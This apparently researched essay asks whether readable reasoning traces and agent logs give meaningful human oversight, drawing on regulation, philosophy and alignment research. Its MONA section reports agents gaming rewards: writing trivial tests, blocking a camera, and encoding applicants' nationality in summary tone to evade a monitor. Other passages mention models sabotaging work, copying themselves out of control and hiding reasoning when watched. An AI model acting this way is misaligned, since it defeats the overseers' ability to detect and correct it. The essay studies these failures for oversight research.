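# Whether step-by-step readability of AI systems gives meaningful human oversight

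## Written steps, whole runs and what oversight requires

An AI system is readable step by step if it leaves a written record of each step of its work in language a person can follow. Many current systems do this. A language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives) writes out its reasoning before it answers. On longer tasks, it also writes out its searches, its commands and its messages to other models. Developers and regulators rely on this record to keep people in charge of increasingly autonomous systems. It is an open question whether reading the steps lets people oversee the whole run, or whether a run can go wrong even though every step reads well.

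### How the steps come about

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it runs all the text so far through a fixed series of layers of arithmetic, which produces a probability for each possible token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes this way before it answers or acts. Users first got it by asking for it, and developers now train models to produce it, often at great length.

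The written steps carry out part of the model's calculation. In the usual design, calculation runs only upwards through the layers, so a result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. A calculation with many stages, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the written text, much as a person multiplying large numbers has to write down the partial products. For this reason *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute among others, treats the chain of thought as a kind of working memory. The argument holds only for hard problems, since a short calculation fits inside the layers and needs no writing. Researchers separately study faithfulness, the extent to which the written reasoning reports what produced an answer.

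An *agent* is a model that works in a loop. Its text includes tool calls, which give the name of a tool and its input values in a fixed format. A surrounding program reads each call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text, reasons about the result and writes its next call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. The model only writes text, and the program carries out any action on a database or payment system.

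That surrounding program is the *scaffold*. The simplest scaffolds connect one model to a few tools. Larger ones divide the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes systems with separate models as planners, executors and evaluators, and others in which an orchestrator assigns tasks to several agents. The scaffold determines what each model sees. It supplies the instructions, retrieves notes from earlier sessions stored in memory and, when a run becomes too long for a model to take in at once, can replace the early part with a summary. Models often pass each other only a conclusion, without the reasoning behind it.

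The *trace* is the written record of a run, including its reasoning text, actions, results and summaries. A *step* is one entry in the trace that a person can read and judge by itself. The *composite* is the whole run or system: the steps together with their order, interactions and joint effect. A reader may not receive the full trace. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI compared its own models with outside ones. It chose outside models that give access to the full chain of thought and named three, which implies that other developers withhold some or all of it.

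### A refund in six steps

In this invented example, an online shop's AI customer-service agent can look up orders, search the shop's policy documents, get a fraud check from a second model, and pay refunds of up to €200 without staff approval. On 7 April, a customer writes that a coffee machine has stopped heating and asks for a refund. The agent's trace follows.

| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
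|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning | The customer reports a fault and wants a refund. The order record comes first. |
| 2 | Action and result | Order lookup: coffee machine, €180, delivery on 12 March, card payment, no refund on record. |
| 3 | Action and result | Policy search: the shop refunds faulty goods in full within 30 days of delivery. |
| 4 | Message from another model | Fraud check: low risk, no unusual activity. |
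| 5 | Reasoning | Day 26 of 30, a fault within the policy, an amount under the limit, low risk. A full refund is due. |
| 6 | Action and result | Refund of €180 to the card: the payment system accepts it. A confirmation email goes out. |

Anyone at the shop can read this in a minute or two and check each entry by comparing the order with the database, the 26 days with a calendar, and the rule with the policy.

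Much is still missing from the trace. The policy search ranked many passages but returned only one. The fraud-check model went through an account history and passed on a single line, and its reasoning is in another log, if anyone kept it. The six entries don't include the shop's standing instructions to the agent, which might well include a push to settle complaints quickly. The trace also doesn't show what the agent would have done on day 31 or for a ruder customer, or what other refunds it paid that day.

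It also contains nothing about records the agent never opened. Suppose the same customer had phoned on 5 April, and another of the shop's agents had given them a €180 store credit for the same machine. That agent entered the credit in a separate ledger, which the order lookup does not cover. "No refund on record" is then literally true, and every later step follows from the ones before it, but the shop has paid twice for one broken coffee machine.

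The example distinguishes three things that people easily confuse. The first is being able to read any given step, which is a property of the record. The shop can read every step.

Whether anyone reads every step depends on the people and hours available. If a shop handles 4,000 refunds a day and a careful reading of each trace takes two minutes, reading them all takes 133 hours, or about seventeen people doing nothing else. Refund traces are also very short. The stream Mitchell and colleagues describe for working agents includes reasoning, tool choices, the values passed to each tool, plans, exchanges between modules and the content produced. It is dense and fast, and it is spread over components that can change or disappear before anyone looks. In their view, even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

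The last is knowing what the whole run does and why. A person who has read all six steps knows that the agent applied the refund policy to a faulty coffee machine. But the run as a whole paid a second time, and no step describes it that way. Conversely, an accountant who adds up the payments and credits for each order at the end of the day would find the double payment without reading any traces.

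### What the rules ask of an overseer

Official bodies mostly start from what overseers have to achieve. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, uses *monitorability* to mean how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of an unsanctioned strategy among the things that monitoring should catch. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as both tracking what agents do while they are in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

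The European Union has put its requirements into law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
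- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine puts out;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The list does not include readable steps. They may help with the first and third items, but an overseer could receive a complete trace from the provider and still have no understanding of the system's limits.

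Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the AI Act's original timetable, all its rules would have applied by August 2027. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the start for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 where the Act lists the use itself as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product already covered by EU safety law. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice on a technology-law site, gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and migration as examples of listed uses, and lifts and toys as examples of products. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A refund agent would ordinarily fall outside Article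 14 altogether. This section uses one as a small model of the problem, and uses Article 14 as the most explicit legal statement of what overseers need.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) object that the list is uneven, since a stop button is a very concrete demand and an understanding of limitations a very vague one, and that it covers the system's output but not its input. That omission is the problem in the shop's case, where the output is easy to interpret and the fault lies in input the system never received. The duty about automation bias requires providers to enable awareness of it, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working context that produce the bias.

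The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers agents in more detail. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report lists auditability and legibility separately among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. *Auditability* means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the run and afterwards. This requires logs of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning that nobody can alter without detection. *Legibility* means that people can understand the agent's decision-making. Under the report's guidance, developers should provide a coherent explanation of each stage rather than simply list actions in opaque logs.

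The refund run is highly auditable, and each entry is readable. But to reconstruct the double payment, an auditor would need the phone agent's trace as well, and a reason to compare the two. The Singapore document also concludes that as action chains grow longer and more complex, people cannot approve each action, so human decisions should come at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

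### What philosophers add

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, ask when oversight is effective, a term they use interchangeably with "meaningful". Since the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, they start with a case where a person actually averts a risk and work backwards to four conditions for effective oversight.

An overseer has *causal power* if some available action would make a relevant difference, which a stop button with a broken wire would not. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see the risk and which action would reduce it. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on that action and follow through. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles lacks it if the job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to do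 the job properly. On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. All four come in degrees, so "effective" always means effective enough for the setting.

A trace bears directly on only one of the four conditions, epistemic access. However readable it is, it does not give the overseer the power to intervene, the ability to stay attentive or the motivation to do the job. The conditions may also depend on each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This is evidence about what people felt rather than what they knew, but it gives some reason to doubt that better records will make up for missing options.

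An older account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners had agreed on "meaningful human control" but not on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) begin by arguing that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally, or may have so little information that they are only pressing a button when a light goes on.

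They then give two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. In one of their examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but was later found to be responding to snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person among the system's designers or users who understands, or can come to understand, its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. Designers must also not make it unduly hard for users to check whether the system lets them do what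 they ought to do.

Whether a system tracks a reason depends on what it would do if the facts were different, but a trace records only one run under the facts as they were. A reader of the wolf classifier's log would have found a long row of correct answers. To find out whether a system tracks a reason, somebody has to change the facts and run it again, or know enough about how it works to predict the result. At the shop, the relevant reason is that one fault deserves one payment. The agent writes the same six steps whether or not the store credit is in the ledger, so its behaviour does not track that reason. A test with two versions of the ledger would show this in a few minutes, but somebody would have to think of varying the ledger.

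The two accounts ask for somewhat different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under control with nobody watching when it acts, if it reliably responds to the reasons of its designers or of those who set the rules for its use. They are concerned with responsibility. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. Sterz and colleagues are concerned with what a particular person can do about a particular risk. Their account better fits AI agents whose work a person reads step by step, but the first account explains why it matters that somebody can say why an agent acted as it did.

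### A three-part test

As a working standard, these demands mean that oversight is meaningful when an overseer can tell in time that a run is going wrong, explain why, and change the outcome.

Being able to tell that something is wrong is the core of epistemic access and of Article 14's requirement that overseers detect anomalies. "In time" means while some available action would still prevent or undo the harm, so the deadline depends on what the system is doing, and a bank transfer needs checking sooner than an email draft. Being able to change the outcome is causal power, which Article 14 describes as the ability to override, reverse and stop. The test doesn't mention self-control and fitting intentions because they are qualities of the overseer, but they still matter, because an overseer who habitually clicks "approve" will fail the test whatever is on the screen.

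The middle part, saying why, is the one people can reasonably dispute. People leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds, without knowing what set it off. But overseers usually have several remedies to choose from, and the right one depends on the cause. The shop could switch its agent off, which would prevent the double payment but also stop thousands of proper refunds. It could refuse this customer, which is fair only if the credit exists. Or it could repair the order lookup, but nobody will think of that without knowing that the lookup is at fault. The explanation needs only enough detail to let overseers pick the remedy and prevent the same error from recurring, so it doesn't have to cover the arithmetic inside the model. Where stopping the system causes little disruption and the alarm is very dependable, overseers may not need even that much explanation, and people who argue for replacing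 understanding with reliability base their case on such situations.

Suppose an employee of the shop reads each day's refund traces in the evening. She is too late for the coffee machine, because the shop paid the money at step 6, seconds after step 5. So the shop adds a pause before any payment and asks for her approval, which gives her real power over the outcome. She reads steps 1 to 5, correctly finds nothing wrong with them, and approves. The run fails the first part of the test, and the question of why never comes up. More material of the same kind, such as longer reasoning, the whole policy document or the fraud-check model's own chain of thought, would help her only if it happened to mention the store credit.

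Connecting the credit ledger to the order lookup would help. Step 2 would then include "store credit of €180, 5 April", and any attentive reader would catch the problem. Philosophers of computer simulation would call the run contingently opaque to her, because better design removes the obstacle, whereas no design could remove essential opacity for the people concerned. The repair is easy, but it took somebody who already knew about the phone call, which was not in the trace, to propose it.

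## The case that readable steps give oversight

Connecting the credit ledger to the order lookup repaired the refund agent, and people who believe that readable steps give oversight expect similar repairs to fix most failures. In their view, if a run went wrong and nobody noticed, the record left something out or packed too much into one step, and designers can add the missing entry or split the large step.

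Supporters of the view that readable steps give oversight hold it in stronger and weaker forms. The strong form is that approving every step, and every way of joining the steps, amounts to approving the whole. A more careful form is that a system trained only on an overseer's judgement of its steps has no incentive to develop plans the overseer couldn't follow. The weak form is only that someone who reads the steps will notice bad intent often enough to make the reading worthwhile. The strong and weak forms imply conflicting advice for developers.

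### Judging the work instead of the result

In an essay for Ought, a non-profit research organisation, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue that we should "supervise process, not outcomes". Most machine learning supervises outcomes. A training program adjusts the parts of a system in whatever direction raises an overall score, and nobody has to know why a change helped. The essay's example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks looks like a model of how a game develops, but training tunes all three together for reward, so that network need not contain anything a player would recognise as a position.

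People can trust a system because its structure makes sense, even when it has no track record. Engineers had no similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

Ought gives two reasons for preferring to supervise process rather than outcomes. First, for many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late to learn from. Second, a system trained on a measure of success learns to raise that measure, and a capable enough system might do so by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People may avoid this failure if they understand the role of each component and have good arguments that it fills that role. Ought calls this "safety by construction". The main difficulty, which Ought concedes, is that training the whole system end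 to end will almost always do better on any single metric, and each such adjustment erodes the meaning of the components.

### One question in small pieces

Supervising a model's reasoning process requires tasks small enough for a person to check. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the term means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Much of the thinking behind it comes from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question slightly too hard for the current model, gives the pieces to copies of the model and combines their answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. The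 method uses no outside measure of success. The published results covered only algorithmic tasks.

The essay on process and outcomes includes a recipe for deciding whether to take iron supplements. Suppose a tired woman of 35 without anaemia follows it (she and the studies below are invented). She first narrows the question to whether iron tablets would make her less tired. She searches for papers, asks the same three questions about each, and discards any paper that fails one. She then sums up the rest. If no papers remain, she broadens the question and searches again.

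| Study | Her question, people like her? | Randomised trial? | Low risk of bias? | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tablets or placebo, 200 tired women without anaemia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: tablets or placebo, pregnant women with anaemia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: survey of runners who buy iron | No | No | No | No |
| D: 40 tired women, no placebo, a tablet maker paid | Yes | Yes | No | No |

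The table contains twelve small judgements. A person can check whether the researchers in study D assigned the tablets at random by reading the paper's methods section, without having an opinion about iron. Different people could check different cells, and someone else could check that the last column follows from the others. On the strong view, if every cell is right and the recipe is sound, the woman can rely on the summary even if no one person has weighed the whole literature.

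But the recipe may not be sound, because the table has no column for side effects. Every cell could be correct and the advice still harmful. A defender would add the column and point out that choosing the columns is one more step that somebody can judge. Ought explicitly treats the division of a task as another subtask. This is a fair reply, but unlike the other subtasks, this one has to be checked by someone who knows what matters about iron, and the table was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

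Splitting a question into subquestions also limits how much unstated information can influence a model's answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models answered each subquestion in a separate context, so they couldn't use hints in the original question without stating them. Their reasoning was much more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought and kept some of the performance gain that chain of thought provides.

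### Marks for every line

Mathematics is the most favorable place to test the strong form, because it is true there. If every line of a solution follows from the lines before it, the answer is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two kinds of *reward model*, a model that scores another model's work. The first learned from whether solutions reached the right final answer. The second learned from about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, where people had marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The second model scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct, so a solution with twenty steps at 99% each would score about 82%.

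A model built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 hard problems, and a reward model picked one per problem. The reward model trained on step-level feedback picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than the one trained on outcome-level feedback. On recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, the success rate was 72.9% with step-level feedback, 63.8% with outcome-level feedback and 61.3% when taking the most common answer. The large models' training sets differed, so the researchers repeated the comparison with small models on identical data, and step-level feedback did better at every dataset size. They attribute this to step-level feedback identifying where a solution went wrong, which a model given only outcome-level feedback has to infer.

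The result is weaker evidence for oversight by steps than it looks. Outcomes guided the people marking the steps, who had the correct final answer in front of them, and the researchers mostly gave them solutions that had already failed a final-answer check. The reward model also missed mistakes in plausible sentences. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The reward model failed to flag a solution that counts five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob by then has two balls of the colour Alice gave him.

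Step-level reward models have changed since 2023. Human marks are expensive, so several groups replaced them with Monte Carlo estimation, as *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) recounts. A program has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. A step then gets a good mark because it tends to lead to the right answer, so the marks again depend on outcomes. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) relayed findings that such reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than the standard datasets, and did worse than models asked to criticise each step in words. By 2025, developers were training reasoning models mainly on final answers.

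Models are nevertheless getting better at checking steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to check steps by writing out its reasoning, with feedback only on outcomes. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, ahead of an earlier 72-billion-parameter step-level reward model but behind OpenAI's o1-mini. Machines can now find errors in a derivation quite well, but this checking no longer involves the person whose approval of each line was supposed to make the whole acceptable.

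### Approval before the consequences

*MONA*, a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes that person's judgement central again. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The essay *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the underlying idea from Christiano through Ought and lists MONA as a newer name for it.

The method changes reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards an agent for its actions and so makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Ordinarily, training pushes the action at step $i$ towards the largest expected value of

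$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing by itself can still come out best if it sets up a large reward later, whether or not anyone understands how. MONA drops all the later terms and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

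Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the action. The approval term, $r^A_i$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task, and it must not depend on seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones where each action looked useful to the overseer in advance.

A move that sets up an incomprehensible scheme earns no extra approval, so training gives the agent no reason to make it, and the overseer doesn't have to recognise a bad plan. But the overseer does have to judge how the move fits into the task as a whole. Someone who read the move alone, with no idea of what should come next, could not supply $r^A_i$.

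Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small environments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit when the program later passed. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

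The loan environment bears more directly on readability. An agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor read everything the agent wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the agent wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with identical figures, it warned that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration".

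A person could have read either summary without objecting. The researchers exposed the ordinary agent by changing the nationality and keeping everything else the same, a kind of test that would also have exposed the shop's ledger problem. The ordinary agent's performance collapsed, while the MONA agent's stayed at roughly the best level possible without using nationality.

The third environment was a grid on which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. MONA worked until the overseer's forecasts became quite noisy, though noisier forecasts meant the agent needed a longer planning horizon to perform well.

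It matters a great deal that the overseer's approval does not depend on results. One variant of the loan test based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, and the hidden signal returned. For the same reason, MONA excludes step scores based on how often a step leads to a right answer.

The method reduces performance, almost by definition, because it also rules out good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. The standard example is Move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and patch. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within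 a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the listed answers. Developers would have to keep steps small enough for somebody to catch that, and an agent would still gain by making each step look better to the overseer than it is.

### Agents that plan in sentences

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a related case about agents that act over longer periods. They describe an agent as a language model plus files of ordinary sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The scaffold gives the sentences those roles by prompting the model for a plan based on the stored beliefs and goals, saving the plan and using it to choose actions. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are agents of this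 kind. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day winning over the neighbours. An observer can find out why by reading the goal in Sam's memory file.

The argument relies on how people explain each other's behavior. Nobody can interpret a human brain neuron by neuron, but courts and employers can investigate discrimination by asking people for their reasons. Philosophers place beliefs, desires and plans at the personal level and the neural machinery underneath at the subpersonal level. A language agent's subpersonal machinery is as opaque as any other neural network, but its personal level consists of stored sentences, and the scaffold ensures that those sentences guide what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this argument, together with their argument that people can state goals more safely in plain language than in a reward function,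 to lower an estimated 10% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to between 0.05% and 1.9%.

One objection is that the underlying model could have aims of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Proponents reply that the model has no information about the scaffold or its own role in driving an agent, and that it doesn't change while the agent runs. To pursue a long scheme, they argue, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

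Much of that answer is out of date. The model inside a current agent receives descriptions of its tools, writes calls to them and receives the results, so its input contains ample evidence that its words cause actions. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which brings back the problem of badly chosen rewards that language agents were supposed to avoid. The point about memory holds up better, because a scheme that continues from one session to the next must still leave something in the files. But the loan agent's summaries suggest that people may read those files without noticing the scheme.

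### Reasoning that has to be written down

The weak form applies most directly to current systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* proposes an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious passages, so that developers can block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. The paper gives two reasons to expect this to work.

One argument is that long reasoning with many steps has to pass through the written text. The position paper adds that the gravest harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control or sabotaging work without detection, require this kind of difficult planning. At least part of the reasoning behind them should therefore appear in the text. People should also be able to understand it, since a model that learned language from human writing tends to use words in their ordinary senses.

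The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down reasoning they could have done without writing. Misbehaving models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. In another case, a model explained that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. But models could lose this habit through further training, or if they detect that somebody is reading their reasoning.

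The signatories acknowledge that even the argument from necessity has limits. It implies only that some reasoning will be visible, so the incriminating part could still be hidden. Some serious harms may require little reasoning, especially as people give agents more high-stakes work, and new designs may let models reason at length without producing text. The signatories therefore recommend monitoring as one safety measure among several. That is enough for the weak claim. A monitor that catches only half of all sabotage still helps, and one that raises many false alarms can be useful where asking the model for another attempt is easy.

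Process supervision conflicts with the strong form because it weakens the reason for expecting candour. Training usually rewards a reasoning model only for its final answer, so the model gains little by making its reasoning look acceptable. Process supervision would reward the reasoning itself, and a model might respond by writing more acceptable reasoning while acting as before. The position paper therefore lists process supervision among the threats to monitoring, but allows that it might improve models enough to justify making them harder to monitor.

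The loan experiment doesn't settle whether reasoning should be left alone. An agent penalised by a monitor learned to hide its use of nationality, which suggests that the penalty caused the hiding. But in one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. In that case, at least, pressure from the monitor probably didn't cause the hiding.

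### Work that no worker understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, made an early objection to the strong form of this case in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The person receives questions in Chinese and returns sensible answers without understanding either. Searle used the story to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky focuses on how little influence the person has over the answers. If an answer is a dinner order, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the choice of dish, and their good character doesn't affect the answers either.

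Yudkowsky claims that good intentions are not *compositional*, meaning that the whole can lack them even when every part has them. In iterated amplification, as Christiano had described it to him, many people each work for a single day on a fragment and pass on messages, and nobody has the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Suppose the workers arrive knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and must together invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. They may be unable to do it, in which case splitting up the work fails on hard problems. If they succeed, they do so by carrying out a procedure that none of them understands, so none of them can tell whether the result serves a good purpose, however decent they are and however carefully they check their own fragment.

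He also doubts that approving a single piece shows as much as it seems to. It is easy to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals.

Replying in the same post, Christiano accepts that decent workers could carry out a harmful procedure, and says he never argued that a system of aligned neurons must be aligned. He argues that unalignment comes from particular pressures during optimisation and "isn't a thing that magically happens". His plan is to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add ability but not the pressures, and repeat. For hidden extras like the phone signals, he wants a smarter overseer with some view of the weaker agent's internal workings. He attributes the remaining disagreement to how far people can break thinking into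 parts, and hopes that experiments on simple tasks will settle it.

This seems right as an answer to Yudkowsky, but it gives up the strong form of the claim. The safety of the whole system now depends on how it came about, and a reader can't learn that from even a complete trace. For example, MONA's loan agent differs from the ordinary one in its training rule, which appears in neither agent's summaries. The reply also covers only harm that some optimisation was aimed at or reached by accident. The shop's agents paid twice for a coffee machine because neither could see what the other had done, not because anything had optimised them to do it.

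### What the position has to assume

The different forms of the position rest on different premises, and some are in better shape than others.

1. The written steps have to be the ones that produce the behaviour. Every form that relies on reading needs this, and researchers test it by measuring faithfulness.
2. People, or monitors they have reason to trust, must judge single steps well. Lightman and colleagues hired labellers who matched the researchers' own marks on at least 75% of screening questions. That was for mathematics, with the right answers supplied.
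3. For the weak form, dangerous runs must involve an intention that takes enough thought to show up in writing. This is plausible for sabotage. It does not hold for accidents.
4. For the form about training, no reward may reach a step because of its later effects. Developers would have to accept weaker systems in return, and current reasoning models, which learn mainly from final answers, don't meet the condition.
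5. For the strong form, the pieces must cover everything that matters to the question, and somebody must be able to tell that they do. In the iron example, that person has to know about side effects before the table can include them.
6. The strong form also needs the approved property to be compositional. Validity in mathematics is: a proof with no invalid step is valid. Keeping to a refund policy is not, since the store credit and the card refund each kept to it and together paid for the same fault twice.

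## The case that a whole can be opaque when every step is readable

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who worked on computer simulation, considered a computation transparent to people if they can break it into steps, each "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with the others" (2004, quoted in Greif, *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*). He thus distinguished accepting each step from accepting the steps in combination.

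The strong form of the case for readable steps also requires approval of every way of combining the steps. The two sides therefore agree on the standard but disagree about whether anyone can approve every combination.

### What makes a process opaque

Humphreys first called simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. In 2009 he defined a process more generally as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly those that matter for trusting the result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Any other opacity is contingent, and better records, more skill or more time could remove it.

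On these definitions, whether a process is opaque depends on who is examining it. The refund run was opaque to the employee who read its trace, but would not have been to a colleague who had taken the phone call. Greif adds that understanding an essentially opaque process is not logically impossible, since a person who reads a million pages an hour is conceivable. The opacity is essential because no realistic means would get actual people past their limits. Humphreys thought most simulations were beyond teams as well, writing that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand them (quoted in San Pedro, *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*).

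The word "relevant" in the definition is vague, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds that this creates a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of a model's climate at one date, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

An agent's run can also be divided into large or small elements. The refund run has six large elements that anyone can know. Its small elements are the billions of multiplications the network did to write each token, and nobody can know them all. According to a 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to a language model's output, and it is not obvious that they always could afterwards. This is correct about the small elements, but someone who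 defends readable steps can accept it and still say that the large ones are enough.

The argument that a whole can be opaque when every step is readable has to hold for a reader who knows the large elements. It might hold because the trace contains too many steps to read, because the steps depend on one another, or because a reader who has checked everything may still not understand why the run came out as it did.

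### Too many steps

Suppose an agent spends a night moving a shop's customer records to a new database and leaves a trace of 5,000 steps. At 30 seconds a step, one person would need about 42 hours to read it, or roughly a working week. If the shop opens with the new database at nine the next morning, that person can't finish reading before the database is in use.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel denies that speed makes a computation opaque, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, yet people can understand it a moment later. This seems right for scientists, who can usually wait. Overseers often can't, because they have to notice a fault while there is still time to act. The database run can be opaque to the person on duty tonight even if an auditor can understand it next week. Humphreys's definition allows for this because it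 refers to a particular time.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) draw a related distinction between two ways someone can fail to know the steps of a computation, which they treat as an argument for its result. The steps may be inaccessible, perhaps because the machine discarded them. Or the person may have all the steps but be unable to survey them, meaning to check every one in the time available. The person on duty at the shop has access to all 5,000 steps but can't survey them.

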